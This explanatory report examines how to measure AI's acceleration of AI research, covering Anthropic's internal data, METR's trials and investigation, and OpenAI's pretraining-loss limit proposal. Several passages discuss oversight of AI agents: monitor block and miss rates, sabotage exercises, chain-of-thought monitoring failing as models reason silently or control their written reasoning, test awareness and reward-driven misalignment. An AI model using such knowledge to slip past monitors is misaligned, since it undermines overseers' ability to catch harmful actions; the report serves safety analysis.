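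Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* called the figures the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index records how the work is divided between Claude and staff, and the same division could produce a wide range of speedups, mostly because it's uncertain how much faster the work that Claude doesn't lead goes. Suppose the percentages are shares of the time the work would take without AI, and that Claude makes the 26 per cent it leads ten times faster. If the 64 per cent at AL3 goes twice as fast and the remaining 10 per cent doesn't change, the whole goes about 2.2 times faster. If the AL3 work goes only 1.2 times as fast, the whole goes about 1.5 times faster.

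Anthropic also disclosed that in August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. Many of them may have been doing small pieces of the same project or checking each other's work, so they don't amount to 30,000 extra researchers.

### Asking staff and running trials

Estimating a speed-up requires knowing how long the work would have taken without AI. The easiest way is to ask the people doing the work. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 research staff, and the median respondent thought Mythos Preview had raised their output about fourfold, according to the news site gentic.news.

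Self-reports are weak evidence because people have to guess how long their work would have taken without AI, and staff who have used AI every day for a year may barely remember working without it. They may also answer a different question from the one the company has in mind. For example, an engineer might use AI to build a chart in an hour that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The engineer can truthfully report a twentyfold gain, but would never have spent 20 hours on the chart, so the company gains only what the chart is worth. Chan and colleagues add that novelty can inflate people's estimates, while rising expectations can lower them. People may also leave out tasks that AI has taken over completely, because they no longer think of them as part of the job.

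A randomised trial can measure AI's effect without relying on people's guesses. In METR's first trial, which used data from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster, but tasks took them 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown no longer applies, but better tools don't make people better at estimating their own speed.

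METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported the raw results in February:

| Group | Change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original developers, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Those who returned for the second trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
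| New developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Tasks that take 18 per cent less time are done about 1.2 times as fast, which is far from what people report in surveys. Both of the later intervals include zero, so the data are also compatible with no speedup.

METR believes the true speed-up was larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put off others. Among those who took part, 30 to 50 per cent said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Timing also became unreliable, because developers often worked on something else while an agent was running.

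Trials therefore get harder to run as AI becomes more useful. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and trials in which everyone gets the same fixed tasks. Another option is to randomise by developer, so that each person uses AI for everything or for nothing, but even more people would probably refuse to join. None of these would show how much AI speeds up an AI company's own staff, who use unreleased models on projects that outsiders can't see. Only the company could run that trial, and it would have to slow some researchers down for a while.

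### The survey behind a safety claim

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees for an important safety claim in its February 2026 risk report. It argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, because the model couldn't replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. Anthropic relied on the survey because Opus 4.6 already did too well on most of the company's autonomy tests for those tests to rule out that it could replace one.

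METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, found several faults in the survey. The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50 per cent. All 16 employees could have chosen it while believing the chance was 40 per cent, which is far from a very low risk.

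METR also thought the survey's wording could nudge people towards low answers. Staff read at the start that the survey was one of the main inputs for deciding whether the model had reached a higher risk level, and a heading above the key question referred to capabilities "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five of the 16 respondents still chose a higher answer at first. Anthropic then contacted those five, but not the people whose answers had implied low risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, though it had only summaries of them.

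Anthropic later reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never given a direct answer, and METR objected that Anthropic had counted this as a no. METR expected Anthropic to correct the error.

METR's more basic objection, which a better survey would not have addressed, is that Anthropic only tried to rule out full automation. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results, progress could speed up enormously even while people still chose the direction.

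METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied largely on evidence from outside the risk report. This included its own tests of the model and months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any risky field of science. An unreleased model has no such record of public use. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review but didn't, and it made no redactions. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact only sensitive details, with no power to veto publication.

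### Results instead of effort

A capabilities index such as the ECI avoids having to value code or agent hours, because it tracks how good the resulting models are. If AI is helping staff build better models faster, scores should eventually rise faster. Anthropic's own version of the index is the source of the 1.9-fold figure.

But more chips, more staff or one unusually large model would raise scores too, so someone has to estimate and subtract those effects. Log-perplexity, a model's average error in predicting text it hasn't seen, doesn't depend on a choice of benchmark tasks, but it also improves with more computing power.

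Chan and colleagues suggest tracking how much less computing power it takes each year to reach a fixed score. This comes closer to measuring improvements in methods, since a company can't improve the figure just by spending more on a training run. However, the figure can improve even when the best models have stopped improving. For example, the computing power needed to score 50 per cent on a test might fall every year while the best score stayed at 75 per cent. Some methods also save much more computing power at large scale, so a company that expands can appear to have found better methods.

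### Fourteen metrics and the oversight gap

In their March 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics in four families:

| Family | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Experimental | AI performance on research tasks; the same tasks done by people, by AI and by mixed teams; how often oversight systems catch an AI told to sabotage research; tests of misalignment; computing power needed for a fixed score |
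| Survey-based | Staff reports of AI use and productivity; AI's part in high-stakes decisions |
| Operational | How researchers spend their time; defects in AI-generated work; real attempts by AI systems to subvert research |
| Organisational | Number of researchers and how widely their performance varies; division of computing power; computing's share of research spending; what AI systems may do without approval |

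Companies would collect most of this data, since they already have payroll, accounting and computing records. Governments would set up confidential reporting for the more sensitive items, such as subversion attempts and how computing power is divided, and could publish industry totals. Nonprofits and other third parties would estimate headcounts and computing use from public sources, design standard surveys and build software that records how researchers spend their time.

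Even simple records, such as hiring figures, need interpretation. AI could reduce the number of researchers a company needs, but it could also make each one more valuable and lead the company to hire more. The share of junior people among Anthropic's technical hires fell from 27 per cent in January 2025 to 9 per cent in June 2026, yet its technical teams kept growing. As iXBT notes, the company was also expanding and reorganising, so AI may be only one cause of the shift.

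Several of the metrics concern control of the research, not its speed. Chan and colleagues define the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. By oversight they mean people understanding the research and using what they understand to steer it, for instance by catching errors. Automation can widen the gap by producing more work to review, by making mistakes that people find hard to spot, or by leaving fewer researchers who know the code well. It can narrow the gap if AI makes fewer errors than people, if it gives researchers more time for checking, or if automated monitors work well. Agents also leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which employees would not accept.

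Anthropic's September disclosure included data on how much oversight its agents get. An automated monitor checks every action on its main agent platform before the agent carries it out. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those go to a person.

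These figures describe the oversight Anthropic achieves but not the gap, because nobody knows how many harmful actions the monitor let through. One blocked action in every 47,000 decisions is about 21,000 per billion. If all those blocks were justified, the monitor missed about 1,100 harmful actions if it caught 95 per cent of them, or about 21,000 if it caught half. Sabotage exercises, in which staff tell an AI to misbehave and check whether the monitor catches it, would give an estimate of the catch rate. But an AI that misbehaves without being told to might be harder to catch, so the real rate could be lower.

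Chan and colleagues also want to know whether safety research is speeding up as much as capabilities research. Companies could ask safety teams and other teams the same survey questions and compare the answers. Anthropic has reported that in one week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of the company's computing power for AI research and development, and about 12 per cent of the part that AI directed. This could mean that AI is especially useful for safety work. But the figures cover only one week, and they measure the computing power used, not how much safer the models became.

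Outsiders would find all of these numbers hard to verify. A company that fears government intervention could understate how much it has automated, which is one reason Chan and colleagues suggest that independent organisations run the surveys. Many of the metrics also lag behind events, and a small change in them can accompany a large change in speed. Under the partial speed-up formula, a company that increases the automated share of its research from 90 to 99 per cent raises the limit on its speed-up from ten times to 100 times, while an automation index rises by only nine points.

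## Pretraining loss as a public yardstick

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published figures on how well its models predict text after pretraining alone, from GPT-3.5 in 2022 to a model still in internal use. AI companies normally keep such figures secret. In the accompanying essay, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki proposed that companies compare their models on this measure, called log-perplexity or pretraining loss. He also wants them to agree on limits that nobody crosses until they have better ways to monitor AI.

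Pretraining loss avoids many of the problems of testing agents. The model only has to predict a fixed text, so testers don't need to choose a harness or a token budget, or decide how to count cheating. Developers can also measure loss at any checkpoint during training. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the company's reply to Pachocki in his 4 December article, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that helps forecast how strong a model will be, but he doubts it would work as the basis for a limit.

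### From next-token prediction to perplexity

At each point in a text, a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Its loss at that point is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is 0 when p is 1 and rises as p falls. The average loss over the whole text is the cross-entropy loss, also called log-perplexity.

Suppose a line of code has four tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.05. The losses are 0.11, 0.22, 0.69 and 3.00, which average about 1.0, close to GPT-3.5's score. The least likely token accounts for three-quarters of the total loss.

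Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. Taylor and McCoy's *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* defines it as the "exponentiated average negative log-likelihood". In the example it is about 2.7, so the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between 2.7 equally likely tokens. A loss of 0.69 gives a perplexity of 2, which is the uncertainty of a coin toss.

Pachocki calls pretrained models compressors because good prediction and good compression are equivalent. A program that compresses a file using a model's predictions can give shorter codes to more likely tokens. At a loss of 0.76, the program needs about 1.1 bits per token.

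The test only works on held-out text, which the model didn't see in training, since a model could otherwise score well by memorising it. OpenAI uses a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. Pachocki chose these figures because the company relies on them most to judge its progress in pretraining. He warns that they would be a poor guide to the abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models trained on.

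### Three flat years and a steep one

OpenAI links several levels of loss to abilities that appeared at about the same time:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | Model | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 | Productive step-by-step reasoning in writing |
| About 0.76 | 2.1 | A later OpenAI model | Solving open problems in mathematics |
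| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Future models | Further "transformative capabilities", not yet known |

Pretraining loss barely changed between 2023 and late 2025. As thezvi points out, GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. The loss started to fall again with GPT-5.3 and had fallen far by GPT-6.2.

Two days after OpenAI published its data, Ajeya Cotra and Jean-Stanislas Denain of METR measured the change by fitting two straight lines to the released models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new pace, OpenAI would get from 0.76 to the 0.68–0.70 range in five or six months, compared with about three years at the old pace.

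OpenAI also plotted an internal model, which has a lower loss than GPT-6.2. Outsiders can therefore see part of the gap between internal and public models on a single scale, though converting that gap into months depends heavily on how fast loss is falling. A lead of 0.01 equals about three weeks of progress at the 2026 rate and more than five months at the earlier rate.

Pachocki attributes the steepening mostly to long-term investments in research and computing power, and in smaller part to automation. But he says AI has already contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models.

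Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, from October 2025, also supports the first part of this explanation. It describes why pretraining had stalled. The very large GPT-4.5 had disappointed, and OpenAI used less computing power to pretrain GPT-5. Researchers had found cheaper ways to improve models, and chips were scarce. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that a run large enough to continue the old trend would have taken at least 200,000 of OpenAI's roughly 500,000 chips. Epoch's researchers expected growth in pretraining compute to resume with GPT-6.

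gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, criticises METR for leaving this background out of its analysis. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model codenamed Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The commenter thinks OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the ideas its staff had accumulated and then scaled up quickly with computing power it already had. On this account, nothing about the curve requires AI to have done the research. gw doesn't claim to know that this is true, only that it is the explanation to beat.

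If the drop is mostly catching up, the curve should flatten once OpenAI has used up the backlog, but too few models have come after the break to tell. METR also plots models by release date, which can distort the slope. If OpenAI held one model back for three months and released the next promptly, the two would appear three months closer together than they were, and progress between them would look faster.

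The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that it held out only a small amount of data. He also mentions a more specific worry about the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens. Its vocabulary grew from about 100,000 tokens in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to about 200,000 in GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary tends to make tokens longer, which makes them harder to predict.

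If the new tokens were 5 per cent longer, for instance, a model as good as GPT-4 would score about 0.96 instead of 0.91. GPT-4o scored about 0.904, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, so there could have been some real progress during the flat stretch. Unless OpenAI corrected for the change, the sevenfold contrast is probably overstated. But a switch in 2024 can't explain a drop in 2026.

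### Comparing one company with another

Microsoft soon published its own figure, 0.819, after running its base model MAI-Base-2 (a base model has had only pretraining) on the same held-out code with OpenAI's permission. In a statement that thezvi quotes, Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, said this was roughly comparable to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Microsoft pretrained it on 16,000 Nvidia chips over 38 days in August and September, according to Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026).

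This result is some evidence against Ord's suspicion. If OpenAI's newer models scored well only because company code had leaked into their training data, a model that Microsoft trained should not have come close to their scores. But the two companies aren't fully independent. Exame notes that Microsoft has a licence to OpenAI's models and products until 2032.

Microsoft could compare its score directly with OpenAI's because both companies use the same tokenizer. Others would first have to convert theirs. Suleyman suggests reporting bits per byte, the number of bits a model would need to compress each byte of the original text:

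bits per byte = loss per token ÷ (0.693 × average bytes per token)

The 0.693 is ln 2, which converts natural logarithms into bits. The token lengths in this table are illustrative:

| Developer | Loss per token | Average token length | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 4 bytes | 0.27 |
| B | 0.76 | 3.5 bytes | 0.31 |
| C | 0.665 | 3.5 bytes | 0.27 |

A and B report the same loss, but A's model is better because it predicts more text with each token. A and C have equally good models, yet a limit of 0.70 per token would stop C and leave A far from it. Any shared limit would therefore need units that don't depend on the tokenizer. Taylor and McCoy built a benchmark that adjusts for tokenizers. Meta's Llama Scout did substantially worse on it than models with far fewer active parameters.

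The choice of test text still affects the result after conversion. A developer that trains mostly on code will look stronger on OpenAI's snapshot than one that trains mostly on books, regardless of which model is more capable overall. Suleyman says that companies will need other test sets, because Microsoft's access to OpenAI's was a special case. Few companies would give rivals their private code, and developers can easily train on a test text once everyone has it.

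Comparisons within one company are more reliable, if the company keeps the text and tokenizer fixed. thezvi therefore urged Anthropic, Google and others to publish their curves even if nobody could compare the curves yet. He thought securities rules might stop Anthropic from doing so before 14 December, but Kaplan published the company's curve ten days before that date. Loss falls over time at both companies.

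### Pachocki's proposal

OpenAI wants developers to agree on a first limit, defined by loss together with other measurements, and on what they must achieve before anyone goes beyond it. Pachocki's example of such an achievement is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which involves reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He also wants shared rules for testing models with a loss of 0.68 to 0.70 before companies first use them. He expects such models to be better at recognising tests and harder to audit with current methods. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he set no first limit and no date.

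Pachocki worries most that AI could start to discover better ways to pretrain AI. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year, and when it switched to a model with a loss of about 0.76, it began to get important results one after another. Pachocki thinks something similar could happen in deep learning as soon as 2027. He accepts that deep learning depends more on experiments than mathematics does, but points out that researchers in the field have often missed simple ideas for years.

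The lower loss may not have caused the mathematics results. thezvi objects that nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. Pachocki himself says that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The figure of 0.68 to 0.70 is therefore an extrapolation. A company might find dangerous abilities before reaching it, or reach it and find none.

A limit on loss has an advantage over a limit on computing power because better algorithms lower loss without extra chips. A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity under the name Tenobrus, considers such efficiency gains a large part of the current acceleration. According to IT之家, Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less. A cap on computing power could miss models like these.

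### Gains that loss doesn't register

Reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan set OpenAI's losses beside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to IT之家:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

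A loss limit of 0.88 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

The flat part of OpenAI's curve is an even bigger problem for the proposal, because someone watching only OpenAI's loss would have seen almost no progress while its models were improving faster. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, at about the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by a trend two to three times as fast as for other models. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* attributes the 2024 acceleration specifically to OpenAI.

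Laws that use the scale of pretraining to decide which models to regulate have the same weakness. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that companies were already turning to reasoning at the time of use to improve their models. Pachocki concedes the point about reasoning. His proposal allows for other measurements alongside loss, and how well it would work depends largely on what those measurements are.

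Even for prediction itself, a lower loss doesn't always mean more correct answers. PYMNTS attributes this caveat to researchers at Google DeepMind. Suppose one model gives the right token a probability of 0.51 every time. Its top choice is always right, and its loss is 0.67. Another model gives the right token a probability of 0.99 on eight tokens out of ten, but only 0.1 on the other two, where it prefers a wrong token. Its loss is lower, at 0.47, but its top choice is wrong a fifth of the time.

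Nobody knows how low the loss can go. Part of any text is unpredictable, such as an arbitrary name that a programmer chose, so even a perfect model would have a loss above zero. If the floor for OpenAI's code were 0.60, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the avoidable error. If it were 0.30, the same step would remove only about a sixth. Pachocki expects progress in loss to slow near the floor while each small gain brings a larger leap in intelligence. If he is right, evenly spaced limits would allow bigger and bigger jumps in capability.

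### What companies would do under a limit

Kaplan invokes Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. Companies usually want to score well on benchmarks, but a limit on loss would give them a reason to score badly, which is easier. A developer could leave most code out of pretraining, score poorly on a code test and later teach the model to program. OpenAI acknowledges that new methods can blur the line between training phases, so the rules would have to define which phase counts and perhaps require tests after the others too.

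A limit on pretraining could also push companies towards more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this might make models less safe, because badly designed rewards encourage score-chasing and misalignment. IT之家 cites automated misalignment scores (lower is better) from Anthropic's system cards, which fall as the pretrained models get larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Four models are weak evidence that more pretraining improves alignment, and Kaplan cautions that models' growing awareness of tests complicates the comparison.

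He does accept one of the main reasons to worry about pretraining. A stronger base model can do more of its reasoning without writing it down, so people who monitor the written reasoning see less of it. Mythos 5.1 was also better than earlier models at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning when asked to. Loss might therefore be more useful as a warning that this monitoring is about to fail than as a measure of general capability. To use it that way, companies would have to show how monitoring success changes as loss falls, and OpenAI's curve doesn't include that data.

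Kaplan favours a combination of measures over a single threshold on loss. He would test finished models on indices such as the ECI, directly measure their ability to evade monitors, track how much AI speeds up research, and embed outside auditors. He also suggests that companies wait before using a new frontier model internally to develop its successor.

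## METR's investigation of progress inside Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, a month before Kaplan recommended capability indices and outside auditors, METR published an investigation of Anthropic that relied on both. METR staff had studied the company's internal data from 12 August to 29 October to find out whether its models were improving faster than before, and whether AI was the reason. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration.

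METR related its conclusions to questions from an article it published in October. It thinks the public needs to understand those questions to judge the risk that developers lose control of frontier AI. The first is how fast capabilities are improving. The assessment also considers how much of any acceleration comes from AI, and whether anything is likely to stop progress from speeding up further. In its summary, which appears in German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR explains its concern that extreme and risky capabilities could emerge suddenly if AI greatly speeds up AI development.

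### What METR could see

Anthropic gave METR test scores for unreleased models, along with sample tasks and how much agents had spent on them. METR also saw records of training compute, efficiency gains in pretraining and reinforcement learning, the amount of code staff merged, and their spending on running agents. Other data covered headcount and which employees deserved credit for which advances. The full list, which Zvi reproduces, also includes surveys from individual teams and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own.

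METR interviewed about 15 key staff. METR and Anthropic had agreed beforehand on a wide scope that excluded especially sensitive topics. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive to share. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic employees who it believes are the company's best-informed researchers on measuring the acceleration. These employees collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's work. Their help probably kept METR from misreading unfamiliar records, but it also made METR dependent on the people whose measurements it was checking.

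METR doesn't accept payment for risk assessments, though Anthropic and other companies give it free access to models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in a statement in ETV Bharat that the company began arranging the project earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating. The project is separate from the embedded evaluators that Anthropic promised in September.

METR's full report was about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information before publication. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk and to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether the findings depended on the redacted material.

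### The doubling

Most of the public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The two indices seem to use different mixes of benchmarks. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd writes that he could not get a clear explanation of the difference. His best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic tasks, while Epoch's is influenced more by difficult mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's more closely for signs of a feedback loop, because coding agents are more useful for AI research.

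METR estimates that AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic calculated that its models had been gaining roughly 15 points a year. At 1.9 times that pace, they would gain nearly 30 points a year, with a confidence interval of about 23 to 42.

METR also considered evidence outside the index and reached an overall estimate of "around twice", though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR is less sure about work with vaguer goals. Its staff disagreed, though most of those on the project came to accept the doubling.

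METR had not expected to find a large acceleration, because it thought that diminishing returns meant one would require a remarkable increase in some input. Ryan Greenblatt, whose rule for combining labour and computing power Kwa used, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Zvi.

### Three unreleased models

Anthropic's own estimates had been lower. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August, Anthropic said AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI. The September system card for Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, but less than a sustained doubling. The card for Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, gave 1.7 times.

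Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR got a higher figure than 1.7 because it included new models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express lists them as Model 2, which finished training in July; Model 3, in August or September; and Model 4, in September or October. Luisa Rodriguez says in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that all three are better than any model the public has seen.

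The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small. If the old pace was 15 points a year, the difference is three points over 12 months, and 1.7 is well inside METR's interval. The unreleased models matter more for the shape of the curve. In April, Anthropic placed Mythos Preview almost six points above its old trend, but Opus 4.7, which it released later, was only about one point above. Those results were consistent with Mythos being a single step up. Three more strong models within a few months make that view much harder to defend.

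The new models don't show whether the pace is still rising or rose just once. METR thinks it may have underestimated the acceleration, partly because some growth rates appear to have increased again recently.

A fair comparison also needs the same kind of date for every model, because mixing them can distort the result. Suppose a chart dated released models by their release and internal models by the end of training, and releases usually came two months after training. Progress that seemed to take 12 months would have taken 14, and a speed-up of 1.9 would shrink to about 1.6.

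### The baseline and the index

The estimated speed-up depends on where the old trend is assumed to end. When Anthropic assessed Mythos Preview in April, it found that progress had become 1.86 times as fast if the change began with Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times as fast if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6. The second figure is higher because nearly all the growth after Opus 4.6 came from the jump to Mythos. METR's starting point of October 2025 gives a full year of later data, so no single model can affect its estimate as much.

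The estimate also depends on whether the old pace was normal. METR acknowledges reasons to think Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 was unusually slow. If a more typical pace would have been 20 per cent higher, the speed-up falls from 1.9 to about 1.6, and some of the acceleration would be Anthropic catching up.

The best models in the industry were already improving unusually fast during most of the period METR compared with the past year. Epoch AI dates the 90 per cent acceleration in its index to April 2024, a month after the start of the period METR used for its overall judgement. If Anthropic's progress was slow during that earlier period, the explanation would have to be specific to Anthropic.

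Reasoning models are another possible cause. Epoch AI found in April 2026 that three of four capability measures had accelerated, and that reasoning models were driving the change. But Anthropic released its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, so the switch to reasoning models itself can't explain an acceleration that began eight months later. More reinforcement learning on such models could have contributed, and some of that work may have relied on AI.

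The AECI consists mainly of tasks whose results are easy to check, so it could rise faster than the models' usefulness in other work, including much research. METR lists this among the reasons it may have overestimated the acceleration. But METR also saw cases where real-world impact grew faster than the AECI.

Larger testing budgets could also create a false appearance of acceleration, as AISI's time horizons showed. METR had data on what agents spent on sample tasks, so it was better placed than outsiders to notice this.

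### AI's share of the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic uses more compute than it did a year ago, but the old trend already included steady growth in compute, so compute could only have made the trend steeper by growing faster. This is evidence against the suggestion in Todd's article that a large increase in training compute might explain the jump to Mythos, at least as an account of the whole year.

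The finding covers the computing power used for training and does not show whether researchers also had more for experiments. More computing power for experiments could speed up the search for better methods even if the final training runs grew no faster. METR had information on this, since it considered whether a shortage of computing power for experiments would slow Anthropic down, but the public conclusion about the cause covers only training.

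METR also considered more conventional explanations, which according to Rodriguez included a hiring spree, a supply of new data and a major research breakthrough. Any of these could have started the acceleration, but METR doubted that they could explain why it lasted. This argument fits the growth model, in which the effect of a single boost soon fades.

However, a series of breakthroughs could sustain the faster pace. Pachocki attributed the recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss mainly to long-term investment, and something similar could have happened at Anthropic.

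METR's best guess is that AI causes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though it regards the number as very uncertain. It thinks other factors had a large role in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since then. If so, AI became the main cause just as the other factors faded, while the overall pace stayed close to double, which is possible but would require some coincidence. Alternatively, the pace may have risen gradually over the year, in which case a single average would not show the increase.

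AI still helps mostly by assisting human researchers. Anthropic staff told METR that autonomous work contributes less, though METR saw some signs that it would soon become more important. McCandlish takes METR's conclusions to mean that AI can't yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.

In October's Slack polls, employees reported a twelvefold gain, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR considers the polls very weak evidence, partly because staff put little effort into their answers.

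Even under Greenblatt's rule, the polls imply faster progress than METR estimates. If every researcher were 12 times as productive and computing power stayed fixed, research would go about 3.9 times as fast (12^0.55), which is outside even the range that would not surprise METR. Either the staff overestimate their gains, or shortages of computing power and other delays cancel out more of those gains than the rule assumes. In another METR survey from early 2026, 349 technical workers reported a median gain in the value of their work of only 1.4 to 2 times, and METR suspected that even this was too high.

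The increase from sixfold to twelvefold may be more informative than either number. If people exaggerate by about the same factor in each poll, the increase still shows that the newer model helps more. But the polls were informal, and the people using the newest internal model may be unusually enthusiastic about AI or do work that suits it.

### The next 12 months

METR looked for bottlenecks that could stop Anthropic's capabilities from advancing over the next year. It saw no evidence of a significant limit on algorithmic progress, data, or computing power for training and experiments. It therefore sees a substantial risk that better models will accelerate progress further.

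This finding is weaker than a forecast that progress will accelerate, because having no bottleneck within 12 months would let progress continue at its current pace but wouldn't speed it up. METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it says it isn't confident in its final view. Some bottlenecks may also become visible only after AI has sped up everything else, as happened with code review at Anthropic.

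According to a post that Zvi quotes, Todd made a bolder forecast by extending the trend in Anthropic's R&D Automation Index: Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and nearly full automation would be plausible by the end of that year. But the remaining tasks may be harder to automate, and the index's steep rise so far is weak evidence of how long automating them will take.

### Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration" threshold

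The doubling matters for Anthropic's safety commitments. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it plans to have as its models become more dangerous, includes a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Rodriguez describes this as the point where AI speeds up research enough for Anthropic to make two years of progress in one. By then, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development.

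In its August risk report, Anthropic said it had not reached the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' assessment and the policy and disagreed, writing that the threshold appeared to have "already been crossed".

Part of the difficulty is deciding what should have doubled. METR's index result implies that Anthropic made roughly two years' worth of progress in the past year, which looks like a doubling. But AI did not cause all of it. If the test is how much faster Anthropic moves with AI than it would without it, one has to remove AI's contribution and compare the two rates. Suppose AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase over the old pace:

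| Overall pace (old pace = 1) | Pace without AI's contribution | Speed-up due to AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 times |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 times |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 times |

METR's central estimate is that AI makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. The overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one before AI's contribution alone doubled it. Anthropic's August standard, whether research moves twice as fast as it would without AI, resembles this test of AI's contribution alone, so the company and Cotra could accept the same data and still disagree.

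However, the calculation probably understates AI's contribution. Staff already had some help from AI before October 2025, so the old pace includes part of its effect. Without AI, diminishing returns might also have slowed progress to below the old pace. Both the overall speed-up and AI's share of it are so uncertain that the data can't show convincingly which side of the threshold Anthropic is on. The company could therefore introduce the safeguards before it is sure that it has crossed the threshold.

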